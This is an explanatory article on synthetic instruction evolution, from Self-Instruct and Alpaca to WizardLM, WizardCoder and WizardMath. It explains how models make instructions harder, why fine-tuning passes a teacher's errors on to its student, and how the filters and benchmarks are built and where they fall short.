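# Synthetic instruction evolution with teacher models: making instructions harder, and the errors students inherit

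## What instruction evolution is, and where errors can enter

Instruction evolution produces training data for language models. A language model rewrites simple instructions, such as "Name three fruits", into harder ones, a model answers them, and another model trains on the resulting pairs. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced the method under the name Evol-Instruct. Its appeal is its low cost, since a model can write difficult exercises far faster than people can. However, no step guarantees a correct answer, and because of how training works, a model that learns from another model's text can learn its mistakes too.

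### Supervised fine-tuning and its loss

During pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a vast body of text. This makes it good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. When Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave unfamiliar tasks to plain GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, in *Self-Instruct*, it mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model further on instructions paired with answers for it to reproduce.

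Write $x$ for the instruction and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the answer, a sequence of $T$ tokens. Write $p_t$ for the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to the token $y_t$ once it has seen $x$ and all the earlier tokens of the answer. The model generates one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of these $T$ numbers, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The loss, which is the number that training drives down, is then the negative log-probability of the answer, written out token by token in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026):

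$$\text{loss} = -\log(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T) = -(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T)$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over all pairs in the dataset, as in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025).

Under this formula, copying the dataset's answer lowers the loss whether or not the answer is true. Suppose the dataset's answer to "What is the capital of Tanzania?" is Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974, and treat the name as a single token. A model that gives "Dar es Salaam" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. A model that gives it 0.05, and most of the rest to Dodoma, has a loss of about 3.0, and training will push it away from the right answer. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Distill Where You Fail*, using the language of reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and earns rewards for them. They describe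 supervised fine-tuning as giving every token of the answer the same fixed credit of 1, as though it were a "gold standard". Reinforcement learning can instead tie the reward to a check. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such training, Verma (2026) says that fine-tuning teaches form, while training against a program such as a unit test teaches judgement.

Even when every answer in the dataset is correct, a low training loss shows that a model resembles the dataset and is only indirect evidence that its answers are right. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, construct a case in which each question has two right answers and one wrong one, and the dataset shows one of the right answers. Model A splits its probability evenly between the two right answers and never errs. Model B gives 5/8 to the answer in the dataset, 1/8 to the other right answer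 and 1/4 to the wrong one. Model B is wrong a quarter of the time, yet it has the lower training loss (0.47 against 0.69) because the loss depends only on the probability of the answer shown. The link between low loss and correctness is weaker still when the answers come from a fallible author.

### Teacher and student

In distillation, a teacher model generates training data and a student model trains on it. The usual aim is a smaller, cheaper student with much of the teacher's ability.

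A trainer with access to the teacher's internals can make the student match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A company's commercial model usually returns only text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) shows that with only text, the general distillation loss reduces to the ordinary fine-tuning loss above, with the teacher's text as $y$. This discards the teacher's probabilities. For example, a teacher that gives Dodoma 0.6 and Dar es Salaam 0.4 will write only one of the names when asked once. Two times in five, the dataset will contain Dar es Salaam, the wrong answer, with no sign that the teacher's probabilities were nearly even.

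Over many examples, the student can learn how likely the teacher is to give each answer. Han and colleagues write the fine-tuning objective as a divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's, which reaches its minimum only when the student gives each answer the same probability as the teacher. Whether the student inherits a mistake therefore depends on how often the teacher repeats it. Suppose a teacher answers variants of one question correctly 70 times in 100 and scatters its 30 mistakes over many different wrong answers. With enough data and capacity, the student's most likely answer is still the right one. If 70 of the 100 answers repeat the same mistake, the student's most likely answer is that mistake. A mistake that the teacher makes consistently is a systematic error, and more data from the same teacher does not reduce it.

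### Where the instructions came from, and why they were too easy

Fine-tuning needs tens of thousands of pairs of instructions and responses, and people are an expensive source. Wang and colleagues point out that people need creativity to think up new tasks and expertise to solve them, and that human-written collections tend to concentrate on a few popular kinds of task. They therefore had a model do most of the writing. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with one worked example. At every step, a program drew six human-written and two model-written instructions from the growing pool and gave them to GPT-3 as examples for writing new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for each new instruction. For classification tasks, it had to write the possible labels first and then an input to suit each label, because when it wrote the input first, its inputs tended to fit one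 label. For example, when asked for exercises in spotting grammatical errors, it produced mostly grammatical sentences.

Simple rules filtered the instructions. A new instruction entered the pool only if its word overlap with every existing one, measured by ROUGE-L, was below 0.7. The rules also removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, texts that were too long or too short, outputs that repeated the input, exact duplicates, and examples in which the same input led to different outputs. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

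Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data, so teacher and student were the same model. Its score on 119 unseen tasks, measured by word overlap with reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9 points. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human-written data, scored 40.8. GPT-3 improved even though only 54% of 200 hand-checked examples were valid in every part, probably because its main problems had been that it did not answer and did not stop, and a wrong answer in the right format can still teach a model to do both.

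Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from the same 175 seeds but used a stronger teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which wrote 52,000 new instructions with answers for less than $500. The student was a different and much smaller model, Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuning it took three hours and less than $100 of computing. In a blind comparison judged by five of the researchers, the student won 90 times and the teacher 89. The test was small and the judges had a stake in the result, but it suggests that the student had come to resemble the teacher closely on everyday requests. Alpaca's answers were also typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which the researchers attributed to the short answers of text-davinci-003. They found that Alpaca wrongly named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, but they did not trace the error to the teacher's data, and it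 may have come from LLaMA's own pretraining.

These collections were large, but their instructions were simple. In the Self-Instruct data, the average instruction was 16 words long and the average output 19. *WizardLM* found a similar weakness in data from real users. It used ChatGPT to rate the difficulty of instructions from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, and most were rated easy or moderate. These ratings are a model's opinion, but the paper's explanation is plausible. Few annotators are experts, and inventing complicated tasks is too tiring to keep up for long. A student trained on easy requests gets little practice with requests that make several demands at once. *WizardLM* therefore used a model to make existing easy instructions harder, starting with Alpaca's 52,000.

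### Four steps and their failures

Methods of this family differ a good deal in detail, but most follow the same four steps:

1. **Seed.** Someone picks a collection of simple instructions. If a model wrote them, as in Alpaca's case, some may be defective from the start.
2. **Rewrite.** A model, the rewriter, makes each instruction harder by adding a constraint, say, or a step of reasoning. It can produce an instruction that is impossible or meaningless.
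3. **Answer.** A model, the answer writer, responds to the evolved instruction. It can be wrong.
4. **Filter.** Rules, programs or models remove bad instructions and answers. They can let an error through, and from there it goes into training.

Suppose the seed instruction is "How long should I boil an egg?" A good rewrite would be "How long should I boil an egg at an altitude of 2,000 metres if I want a soft yolk?" This is harder because the answer depends on knowing that water boils at about 93 °C at that altitude, so the egg needs longer. A bad rewrite would be "How long should I boil an egg if I want a hard yolk and the water must stay below 50 °C?" This also adds a constraint, but yolk does not set below 50 °C, so no cooking time can satisfy the request.

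The answer writer responds to the good rewrite with "Water boils sooner at altitude, so take the egg out a minute earlier than you would at sea level." This answer is fluent and gives a reason, but the advice is backwards. The answer writer might respond to the bad rewrite by saying that the task can't be done, which would make a useful training example, or it might make up an answer such as "about forty minutes".

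Both wrong answers then pass the filter under Self-Instruct's rules, because they are of normal length, do not repeat the question and do not duplicate anything in the pool. *WizardLM* has four different filter rules, but none of them checks whether an answer is true. So the pair about altitude enters the dataset, and the student's loss falls as the student gives more probability to "a minute earlier".

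Van Duijn and colleagues list the usual ways to filter out incorrect answers: compare the answer with one from a human, check it with a program or a judge (a language model that scores answers), or have the model answer several times and see whether the answers agree. The egg question has no human answer to compare against, because a model had just invented it, and no program can test the advice. A judge helps only if it gets the physics right. Comparing repeated answers catches scattered mistakes, but a teacher with a systematic error will give the same backwards advice every time. Code and mathematics are easier to check, because a program can often run the code or verify the result. For open-ended requests, according to the textbook, a trustworthy reference may not exist.

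Impossible instructions are also hard to avoid. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built prompts by adding randomly chosen constraints to simple requests, and found that the constraints could conflict, such as a demand for five paragraphs and a limit of twenty words. They added at most three constraints to each prompt, had a language model look for illogical combinations, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. Editing by hand is much less feasible for the hundreds of thousands of prompts a rewriter can produce than for the about 500 in their test.

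The rewriter is meant to produce instructions that models handle badly, because a student gains little from practising what it can already do. But a model also writes the answers, and it is often the same model. Making an instruction harder therefore increases what the student could learn from a good answer, but makes a good answer less likely. Better filtering reduces this problem without removing it.

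### The tests

A handful of tests recur in this literature, and they measure rather different things.

- **IFEval**, the test by Zhou and colleagues, has 541 prompts with 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. An answer can meet every constraint and still be false.
- **GSM8K**, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced, is a set of 8,500 school mathematics word problems.
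- **HumanEval**, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written programming problems that call for short programs in Python, and runs each program against unit tests. The test cases are public, so, as *Eval Factsheets* (2025) warns, a model may have met them in training.
- **MT-Bench** and **AlpacaEval** have a judge score the answers. Van Duijn and colleagues describe such scores in general as correlating highly with human preference, which is not the same as correctness.

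## WizardLM: the original method for rewriting instructions

Evol-Instruct consists of six prompts, a loop that applies them repeatedly, and four rules for discarding failures. Researchers at Microsoft and Peking University released it as a preprint in April 2023 and published a revised paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Both the paper and the student model are called WizardLM, so the paper's name appears in italics below. One model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo (called ChatGPT here), rewrites the instructions, answers them and does part of the filtering. Relying on one model makes the method cheap and easy to copy, but leaves very few ways to detect ChatGPT's errors.

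### The six prompts

Five of the prompts make an existing instruction harder, which *WizardLM* calls in-depth evolving. The remaining prompt, in-breadth evolving, produces a new instruction on a rarer subject. The right-hand column below shows what each prompt might produce from the egg question in the previous section. These examples do not come from the paper.

| Operation | What the prompt asks for | Possible rewrite of "How long should I boil an egg?" |
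|---|---|---|
| Add constraints | One more constraint or requirement | How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk and a firm white? |
| Deepen | More depth and breadth in the question | How do an egg's size and starting temperature change the boiling time, and why? |
| Make concrete | Specific concepts in place of general ones | How long should I boil a 60-gram hen's egg straight from the fridge? |
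| Require more reasoning | An explicit request for several steps of reasoning | Work out step by step how long to boil an egg at 2,000 metres. |
| Complicate the input | Data in a given format, such as a table or code | Here is a table of egg weights and boiling times. What time would suit a 70-gram egg? |
| In-breadth evolving | A new, rarer instruction in the same domain | How do I make a century egg? |

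The in-depth prompts share most of their wording. They tell ChatGPT to act as a "Prompt Rewriter" and make the instruction harder for "famous AI systems (e.g., ChatGPT and GPT4)". The rewrite must keep any table or code from the original. It must also be reasonable, and people must be able to understand and respond to it. The in-breadth prompt sets the same condition for its new instructions, but nothing later in the process checks whether ChatGPT complied.

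Four of the prompts let the rewriter add only 10 to 20 words. The researchers wanted each step to make the instruction just "a bit harder" because they expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to harm the student's performance on other tasks. The prompt for complicating the input has no such limit, which would be impractical because a block of code alone may run to a hundred words. Unlike the others, this prompt gives ChatGPT finished examples. In one, the bare request "Shell scp file" becomes a question from someone trying to copy a file from a server through its only open port, with the failed command and error message pasted in.

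In-breadth evolving changes an instruction's subject but keeps its length and difficulty about the same. The new instruction has to stay in the same domain, so the seed instructions still largely determine what the final dataset is about. The researchers wrote all six prompts by hand, whereas in the later Auto Evol-Instruct a model writes the rewriting rules.

### Four rounds of rewriting

The process starts with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and runs for four rounds. In each round, a program picks one of the six prompts for each instruction at random, with equal probability, and ChatGPT rewrites the instruction using that prompt. ChatGPT then receives the new instruction alone and writes an answer. If the pair passes the elimination rules, the new instruction joins the pool and is the starting point for the next round. If it fails, the old instruction returns to the pool unchanged for another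 attempt.

With six equally likely prompts, the chance that a seed is never rewritten with the in-breadth prompt in four rounds is $(5/6)^4$, or about 48%. So if no rewrite fails, roughly half of the seeds get harder in all four rounds, and the others turn into a different question at least once.

A rewrite counts as a failure in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT judges that the new instruction has the same constraints, depth and breadth as the old one.
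- The answer contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words. The researchers had noticed that such answers often meant that ChatGPT was struggling.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and stop words (words such as "the" and "of").
- The new instruction contains phrases that ChatGPT has copied from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

The researchers report making 52,000 × 4 × 3, or 624,000, requests to ChatGPT. The factor of 3 fits one request to rewrite the instruction, one to answer the new instruction and one to compare it with its predecessor. That leaves no request for checking the answer or for generating a second one to see whether they agree.

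The final set contained 250,000 instructions. Four rounds of 52,000 rewrites give at most 208,000 new ones, so the total must include the original seeds and about 198,000 rewrites. The four rules together therefore removed only about 5% of what ChatGPT produced. The researchers trained on a random sample of 70,000 instructions to match the amount of data behind Vicuna, another student model. About a fifth of the sample would have been Alpaca's original, unrewritten instructions.

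### From "1+1=?" to the Goldbach conjecture

The paper illustrates the method with a tree of eleven questions that grows from the seed "1+1=?". Some are good questions. "What is the value of x, if x^3 + 2x + 3=7?" has exactly one real solution, about 1.18, which takes some work to find because no fraction solves the equation. "In what situation does 1+1 not equal to 2?" also has sensible answers. For instance, a clock shows 1:00 two hours after 23:00, and in arithmetic that wraps around in the same way but has only the numbers 0 and 1, 1+1 is 0. In-breadth evolving then moves from sums to questions about the speed of light and photosynthesis.

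Another question in the tree, "How to prove 1 + 1 = 2 in the Goldbach Conjecture?", makes no sense if taken literally. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. It has no bearing on 1 + 1 = 2, because 2 is not above 2 and 1 is not a prime. It is also a single unproved statement, not a system of axioms, so it is unclear what proving something "in" it would mean.

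A more charitable reading is that the question asks for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which is commonly called "1+1" in Chinese, meaning one prime plus one prime. *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, uses the shorthand this way, alongside "1+2" for a weaker result that the mathematician Chen Jingrun proved. The rewriter may have picked up the association from similar text, though that is a guess. Nobody had a proof of the conjecture in 2023. It was still open in September 2026, when, according to 新智元, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version in which the two numbers need not be prime but must each have an odd number of prime factors. On either reading, ChatGPT could not have supplied the proof, and the best answer would have been to explain the misunderstanding.

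Only the elimination rule about "sorry" could remove the question about the Goldbach conjecture and 1+1=2. The comparison with the previous instruction would not, because ChatGPT has to judge only whether the two are equal, and this question is plainly different from the others in the tree. The question also copies nothing from the rewriting prompt, and any ordinary answer contains more than stop words. Whether the "sorry" rule applies depends on how ChatGPT phrases its answer. If it replies, "I'm sorry, but the Goldbach conjecture is about sums of primes and has nothing to do with 1+1=2," the answer is correct, but the rule deletes it. If ChatGPT instead writes 200 words of invented proof, the pair passes. The same correction without the apology would also pass and would make a good training example, but the rule doesn't distinguish it from the invented proof.

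Two other questions in the tree have similar problems. "How many times faster is light than sound in a vacuum?" has no answer, because sound does not travel in a vacuum. Another gives a few lines of Python that pick a random whole number x, then asks for the value of `1/(math.sqrt(x) + x^2)`, which has no single value because x is random. The code would also fail to run, because `^` does not mean "to the power of" in Python and causes an error here. That makes three defective questions out of eleven. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the proportion is not an estimate for the full dataset. But they presumably chose them to show the method working, and a filter that removes one rewrite in twenty for other reasons would miss most defects of this kind.

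### How much the student gained

The student was Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the paper compares the trained student with two other models built on the same base. Vicuna was trained on 70,000 conversations that people had posted on ShareGPT, so real users had written its instructions. The researchers trained a new version of Alpaca for the comparison, using the Self-Instruct method to extend its data to 70,000 examples and replacing the old answers with ChatGPT's.

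| Test | Alpaca 13B | Vicuna 13B | WizardLM 13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 46.63 | 50.84 | 52.92 | 70.0 |
| TruthfulQA (resisting common falsehoods) | 41.62 | 52.68 | 50.55 | 47.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.2 | 12.5 | 24.0 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.35 | 24.34 | 37.15 | 80.8 |
| AlpacaEval (GPT-4 as judge) | 33.25 | 70.43 | 75.31 | 89.37 |
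| MT-Bench (GPT-4 as judge, out of 10) | 4.78 | 6.21 | 6.35 | 7.94 |
| WizardEval (GPT-4 as judge, ChatGPT = 100) | 76.6 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 100 |
| Average of all nine tests | 43.44 | 54.60 | 58.96 | 76.15 |

The average also includes two multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, on which the three students differ less. All these models are long out of date, and only the differences between the students still matter.

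The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative in the paper because the main difference between the two students was their instructions. Both started from the same base model and trained on the same number of examples with answers from ChatGPT. WizardLM solved more than four times as many of the GSM8K problems and more than twice as many of the HumanEval problems. Solutions in both tests are either right or wrong, so the scores don't depend on a judge's taste. The researchers later repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B, a base model from outside the LLaMA family, and the gap in average score was about as large (52.87 against 65.81).

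The comparison does not control for answer length. Harder instructions tend to get longer answers, so WizardLM probably trained on more text than Alpaca, even though both used the same number of examples. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer worked answers rather than harder questions.

WizardLM's lead over Vicuna is smaller, and Vicuna wins only one of the nine tests, TruthfulQA, by two points. That gap is too small to conclude that the evolved data made the student less truthful, but the large gains in mathematics and programming clearly did not extend to truthfulness.

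Ten human annotators also ranked the four models' answers to WizardEval, a set of 218 instructions that the researchers had collected from sites such as GitHub, Reddit and ShareGPT. The annotators didn't know which model had written each answer. They preferred WizardLM to both Alpaca and Vicuna, and their agreement was good, with a kappa above 0.6 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

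Averages over such different tests can hide large differences between a model's scores. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the same base model on 70,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks such as classification and question answering. This student scored 54.90 on MMLU, higher than WizardLM, but only 2.86 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Training on short, narrow tasks evidently prepared it for multiple-choice questions but did little to prepare it for conversation.

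### Other seeds, more data and another rewriter

The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time and kept the 13B student.

| Version | Average | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | WizardEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Alpaca seeds, ChatGPT, 70,000 examples) | 58.96 | 37.15 | 24.0 | 75.31 | 89.1 |
| ShareGPT seeds | 61.87 | 31.46 | 25.0 | 86.32 | 99.3 |
| All 250,000 examples | 60.30 | 37.46 | 25.6 | 78.10 | 90.3 |
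| Llama-2-70B-Chat in place of ChatGPT | 56.27 | 33.83 | 19.5 | 70.47 | 84.5 |

In *WizardLM*'s results, a difference of about one point in the average score is hard to tell from noise. The paper reports no repeated training runs, but it gives scores for the same student at three points near the end of training. Over the last sixth of training, the standard version's average moved from 57.92 to 58.96, and its MMLU score fell by almost two points and then rose by more than two.

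By that standard, the gain from using all 250,000 examples is doubtful. The student trained on more than three times as much data and gained 1.3 points. On HumanEval, it solved about three more problems out of 164.

Seeds from ShareGPT made a bigger difference. The scores from GPT-4 as a judge rose sharply, while the GSM8K score fell by almost six points. To find the cause, the researchers had ChatGPT classify 2,000 instructions from each source, and 11.8% of Alpaca's were about mathematics, against 4.3% of ShareGPT's. This fits the design, since none of the six prompts is meant to move an instruction into another domain. The jump on WizardEval should be read with some caution, because part of that test also came from ShareGPT. But the AlpacaEval score also rose by eleven points, so a shared source is unlikely to explain everything.

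ShareGPT's instructions were harder than Alpaca's to begin with, but there is probably a limit to how hard seed instructions can usefully be. Argilla's *Create an evol-instruct dataset*, a tutorial for rebuilding the method with open-source software, mentions an attempt to start from a collection of already complex instructions. The attempt produced few new instructions, and those were poor or contained hallucinations. Argilla gives no figures, so this is an anecdote, but one would expect such results when a rewriter has to make a difficult request even harder.

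When Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, replaced ChatGPT, the average score fell by 2.7 points but stayed above Vicuna's. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the method does not depend on ChatGPT. The cause of the drop is unclear, since worse rewriting and worse answers would both lower the score. The paper describes Llama as replacing ChatGPT in the evolution but does not specify whether it also wrote the answers. Later experiments with smaller rewriters had to separate the two effects.

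### Did the instructions become harder with each round?

The researchers took 600 instructions from Alpaca, ShareGPT and the four rounds, and had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and five people rate their difficulty from 1 to 10. The people's ratings averaged 3.15 for Alpaca, 4.55 for ShareGPT, and 5.51, 5.86, 6.49 and 6.82 for the four rounds. ChatGPT's ratings were close to theirs, with 7.08 for the fourth round. GPT-4 gave lower scores throughout, with 5.54 for the fourth round, but ranked the rounds in the same order.

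About two thirds of the total increase came in the first round, according to each rater. The later rounds cost just as much but added much less. The word limit may be part of the reason, since another 15 words change "Name three fruits" far more than they change a long paragraph of requirements.

The researchers also trained a separate student on each round's data, about 52,000 examples per round, and the average score over the nine tests rose from one round to the next. This is their main evidence that difficulty itself helps. The amount of data was about the same each time, so it cannot explain the trend, but answer length could explain at least part of it, because answers probably got longer as the instructions got harder.

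The ratings also don't distinguish hard questions from broken ones. The model is instructed to rate "difficulty and complexity" with a single number and give no reasons. It might well give the question about 1+1 and Goldbach's conjecture a 9.

### The comparison with ChatGPT

The preprint of *WizardLM* made a bolder claim than the published paper. Its student was smaller, with 7 billion parameters, and human raters compared it with ChatGPT. On the most difficult questions, they preferred WizardLM's answer 42.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 35.0%, and the abstract included this result. On the whole test, however, the raters preferred ChatGPT, by 40.8% to 28.0%, and when GPT-4 judged the answers to the most difficult questions, it did not rate WizardLM's higher.

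It would be surprising if a small student beat its teacher on the questions that are hardest for the teacher, since the student learned from answers the teacher wrote. The test was small and the most difficult questions were only part of it, so the eight-point lead is weak evidence and could be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that people find it hard to check long answers to difficult questions and may judge them by how thorough and orderly they look. Fine-tuning teaches a student to write answers that look this way, whether or not the content is right.

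The ICLR abstract no longer compares WizardLM with ChatGPT and claims only that it outperforms students such as Alpaca and Vicuna, which the evidence supports much better. The older claim about ChatGPT is still in the abstract on *WizardLM*'s preprint page, which the researchers last revised in May 2025. Argilla's tutorial makes a stronger claim, that WizardLM surpasses ChatGPT in "both human and automatic evaluations". The tutorial's evidence is that WizardLM reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's ability on 17 of 29 skills, which would mean that it was close to ChatGPT on those skills but not ahead.

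The published results give good reason to distrust such percentages. GPT-4's ratings gave the student with ShareGPT seeds a score of 99.3 on WizardEval, where ChatGPT's score is 100 by definition. Yet the same student solved 31% of the GSM8K problems, compared with ChatGPT's 81%, and 25% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 48%. A student can evidently learn to write like its teacher, well enough to satisfy a strong judge, long before it can solve the same problems.

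### One model in three roles

WizardLM uses ChatGPT to rewrite instructions so that they are harder for ChatGPT to answer, and then uses ChatGPT to answer them. If the rewriting succeeded completely, the answers would be wrong. The method still worked well, even though no step in it checks whether the answers are correct.

The most likely reason is the large gap in ability between teacher and student. ChatGPT solved 81% of the GSM8K problems and Alpaca solved 8%, so many questions were too hard for the student but well within the teacher's ability. Most of the evolved instructions probably fell into that range, where the student could learn a lot from ChatGPT's answers despite the errors in them. With a stronger student, the range is narrower. The teacher then gets a larger share of the useful questions wrong, so failing to check its answers does more harm.

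The rule about "sorry" is the only one that comes close to checking answer quality, and it depends on the teacher, ChatGPT, briefly apologising when it cannot answer. It misses wrong answers that show no sign of doubt. A case study in the *WizardLM* preprint includes such an answer, although it came from the student model. WizardLM expanded RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots) as "Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Function Approximation" and explained this non-existent technique at length. If ChatGPT had written the same answer during data generation, it would have passed all four rules.

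The rule also removes many of the examples from which a student could learn to admit that it does not know something or to decline a harmful request, because ChatGPT of that period usually did both with a short apology. The paper does not measure how this affected WizardLM, but a student trained on few refusals is probably less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Mistakes in the instructions can also build up over the rounds. ChatGPT writes every answer from scratch, so a wrong answer in one round does not affect the next, but a defective instruction that passes the elimination rules becomes the starting point for further rewriting. Suppose that each round damages 5% of the sound instructions undetected, and that a damaged instruction stays damaged. The share of damaged instructions after four rounds is then $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. Among the instructions pooled from all four rounds, it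 is about 12%. In-breadth evolving would lower these figures somewhat, because a new question may not carry over the defect. The elimination rules would raise them. They return an instruction to its earlier, easier form when ChatGPT apologises for being unable to answer, but if ChatGPT bluffs, the defective instruction stays in the pool and the next round makes it harder.

GPT-4, the judge in three of the nine tests, came from the same company as ChatGPT, and judges can favour the output of models related to them. That might inflate the scores of any student that learned from ChatGPT, including WizardLM, Alpaca and Vicuna, so it is a bigger problem for comparing these three with outside models than for ranking them against each other. WizardLM's lead over the other two is clearest in mathematics and programming, where the results do not depend on a judge.

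## Code, mathematics and rules the model writes itself: from WizardCoder to Auto Evol-Instruct

*WizardLM* applies the same six prompts to requests for programs and requests for recipes, but what makes a task hard depends on the subject. A limit on running time can make an easy programming exercise difficult, but it is irrelevant to a cooking question. In mathematics, adding one careless condition can leave a problem with no answer. Researchers at Microsoft and several universities therefore wrote separate rewriting rules for code and for mathematics, and later had a model write the rules.

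### Rules for code

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, started from Code Alpaca, a set of about 20,000 simple programming instructions that a model had generated. ChatGPT both rewrote and answered them. The rewriting prompt asks for a slightly more difficult question and suggests one of five methods:

- add a constraint or requirement in about ten words
- replace a common requirement with a rarer, more specific one
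- add reasoning steps if the problem needs only a few
- supply a piece of wrong code as a misleading reference
- set stricter limits on time or memory, but not often

The last two make sense only for code. Suppose the seed instruction is "Write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list add up to 10." The obvious program compares every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons for a list of a million numbers. If the rewrite adds a dozen words requiring a running time proportional to the length of the list, that program no longer qualifies. A different algorithm does, which goes through the list once, checks for each number $x$ whether $10 - x$ has already appeared, and then stores $x$.

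Most rewrites change less than that. One of the paper's examples starts with a query for all entries in a database whose category is "clothes". The first round excludes the brand Nike, and the second restricts the price to between 100 and 500. The third limits the results to red or blue items, sorts them from newest to oldest, and returns at most ten. The final task is clear and has a definite answer, but it is longer rather than deeper, because each requirement adds an independent piece to the query.

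After each round, the researchers fine-tuned a student on all the data so far and tested it on a separate set of programming problems, intending to stop when the score fell. The score peaked after three rounds, and the final dataset had about 78,000 examples. *WizardLM* had no such stopping rule. Luo and colleagues could tell from a falling score that a round had done harm, but not which of its pairs were bad, and they describe no step that runs the code in the answers.

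The student based on StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, solved 57.3% of the HumanEval problems, while StarCoder itself solved 33.6%. Luo and colleagues also tested whether harder instructions might help only because their answers are longer, an objection that applies to *WizardLM*. They trained one student on 2.3 million tokens of seed data and another on the same number of tokens from the first round of rewriting. The first scored 44.5% and the second 51.8%, a difference of about 12 problems out of 164, so extra text cannot be the whole explanation.

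Separate students trained on rounds one to four, with about 19,000 examples each, scored 56.1%, 53.0%, 54.3% and 51.2%. All four beat the 45.7% scored with the seeds, but no later round beat the first. The rounds differ by only a few problems, so the results don't prove that further rewriting does harm, but they suggest that later rounds are useful mainly as additional data.

### Mathematics, harder and easier

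*WizardMath* (2023) also makes problems easier. GPT-4 starts from the training problems of GSM8K and of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and rewrites each one over five rounds. Three rounds are "upward", making the problem harder, and two are "downward", producing either an easier version or a new, easier problem on another topic. The easier problems let a weak student practice at a level between what it can already do and what the competition problems require. Removing duplicates and problems that resembled the test questions left 418,000 problems, and GPT-4 wrote the solutions.

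Both prompts have GPT-4 list the parts of the problem that it could change, plan changes to at least three of them, write the new version and review it. They also require a clear way to determine the value of any new variable. A vague term usually makes a calculation impossible, even if it would be acceptable in an essay question.

In one seed problem, Bill is making four batches of muffins with 12 ounces of fruit each. Blueberries cost \$5 for 6 ounces and raspberries \$3 for 8 ounces, and the question is how much he saves by choosing raspberries. He needs 48 ounces, which is eight cartons of blueberries for \$40 or six of raspberries for \$18, so he saves \$22. In the rewritten version, Bill and Jane each make six batches, and blueberries are discounted by 20%. They need 144 ounces, which is 24 cartons of blueberries for \$96 or 18 of raspberries for \$54, so they save \$42. This version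 takes two more steps and is still sound. In a downward rewrite, which is not from the paper, the question might be only what six cartons of raspberries cost.

Several of the other examples in the paper went wrong:

- A problem about a 10-foot snake whose head is a tenth of its length lost both numbers. The new version speaks of "a certain fraction" and has no numerical answer.
- A week of cycling acquired four rainy days, three snowy ones and two sunny ones.
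- The smallest whole number whose cube ends in 888 is 192. The rewrite adds that it must be divisible by 3, which 192 already is, so the new condition changes nothing.
- A product of ten numbers from 2 to 92 lost its first factor, which changes the remainder after division by 5 from 4 to 2.

The problem about the product still has a correct answer, but it is no longer the one in the seed dataset. This is a general drawback of rewriting math problems, because every problem in GSM8K and MATH comes with a reference solution, and a successful rewrite makes that solution unusable.

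The researchers trained Mistral-7B on different combinations of rounds.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 59.7 | 15.1 |
| Original + first downward round | 71.9 | 30.3 |
| Original + first upward round | 73.7 | 33.4 |
| Original + two downward rounds | 74.5 | 34.7 |
| Original + first two upward rounds | 77.1 | 38.6 |
| Original + all five rounds | 81.2 | 46.2 |

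One round of harder problems raised the GSM8K score by 14 points, and one round of easier problems raised it by 12. Since easier problems helped almost as much, difficulty can hardly be the main cause of the gain. More likely causes are the larger number of problems and the detailed solutions GPT-4 wrote for them, whereas people had written the solutions to the original problems.

*WizardMath* also tackles wrong answers directly. Its researchers warn that students like WizardLM and WizardCoder can pick up hallucinations from the teacher. They trained two reward models, one to score the quality of a problem and the other to score each step of a solution. They then trained the student further with reinforcement learning. Its reward was the problem's score multiplied by the score of the solution's worst step, so a single bad step could lower the reward for an otherwise good solution. The student's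 GSM8K score rose from 82.8 to 87.2 with the step scores alone and to 90.7 with both.

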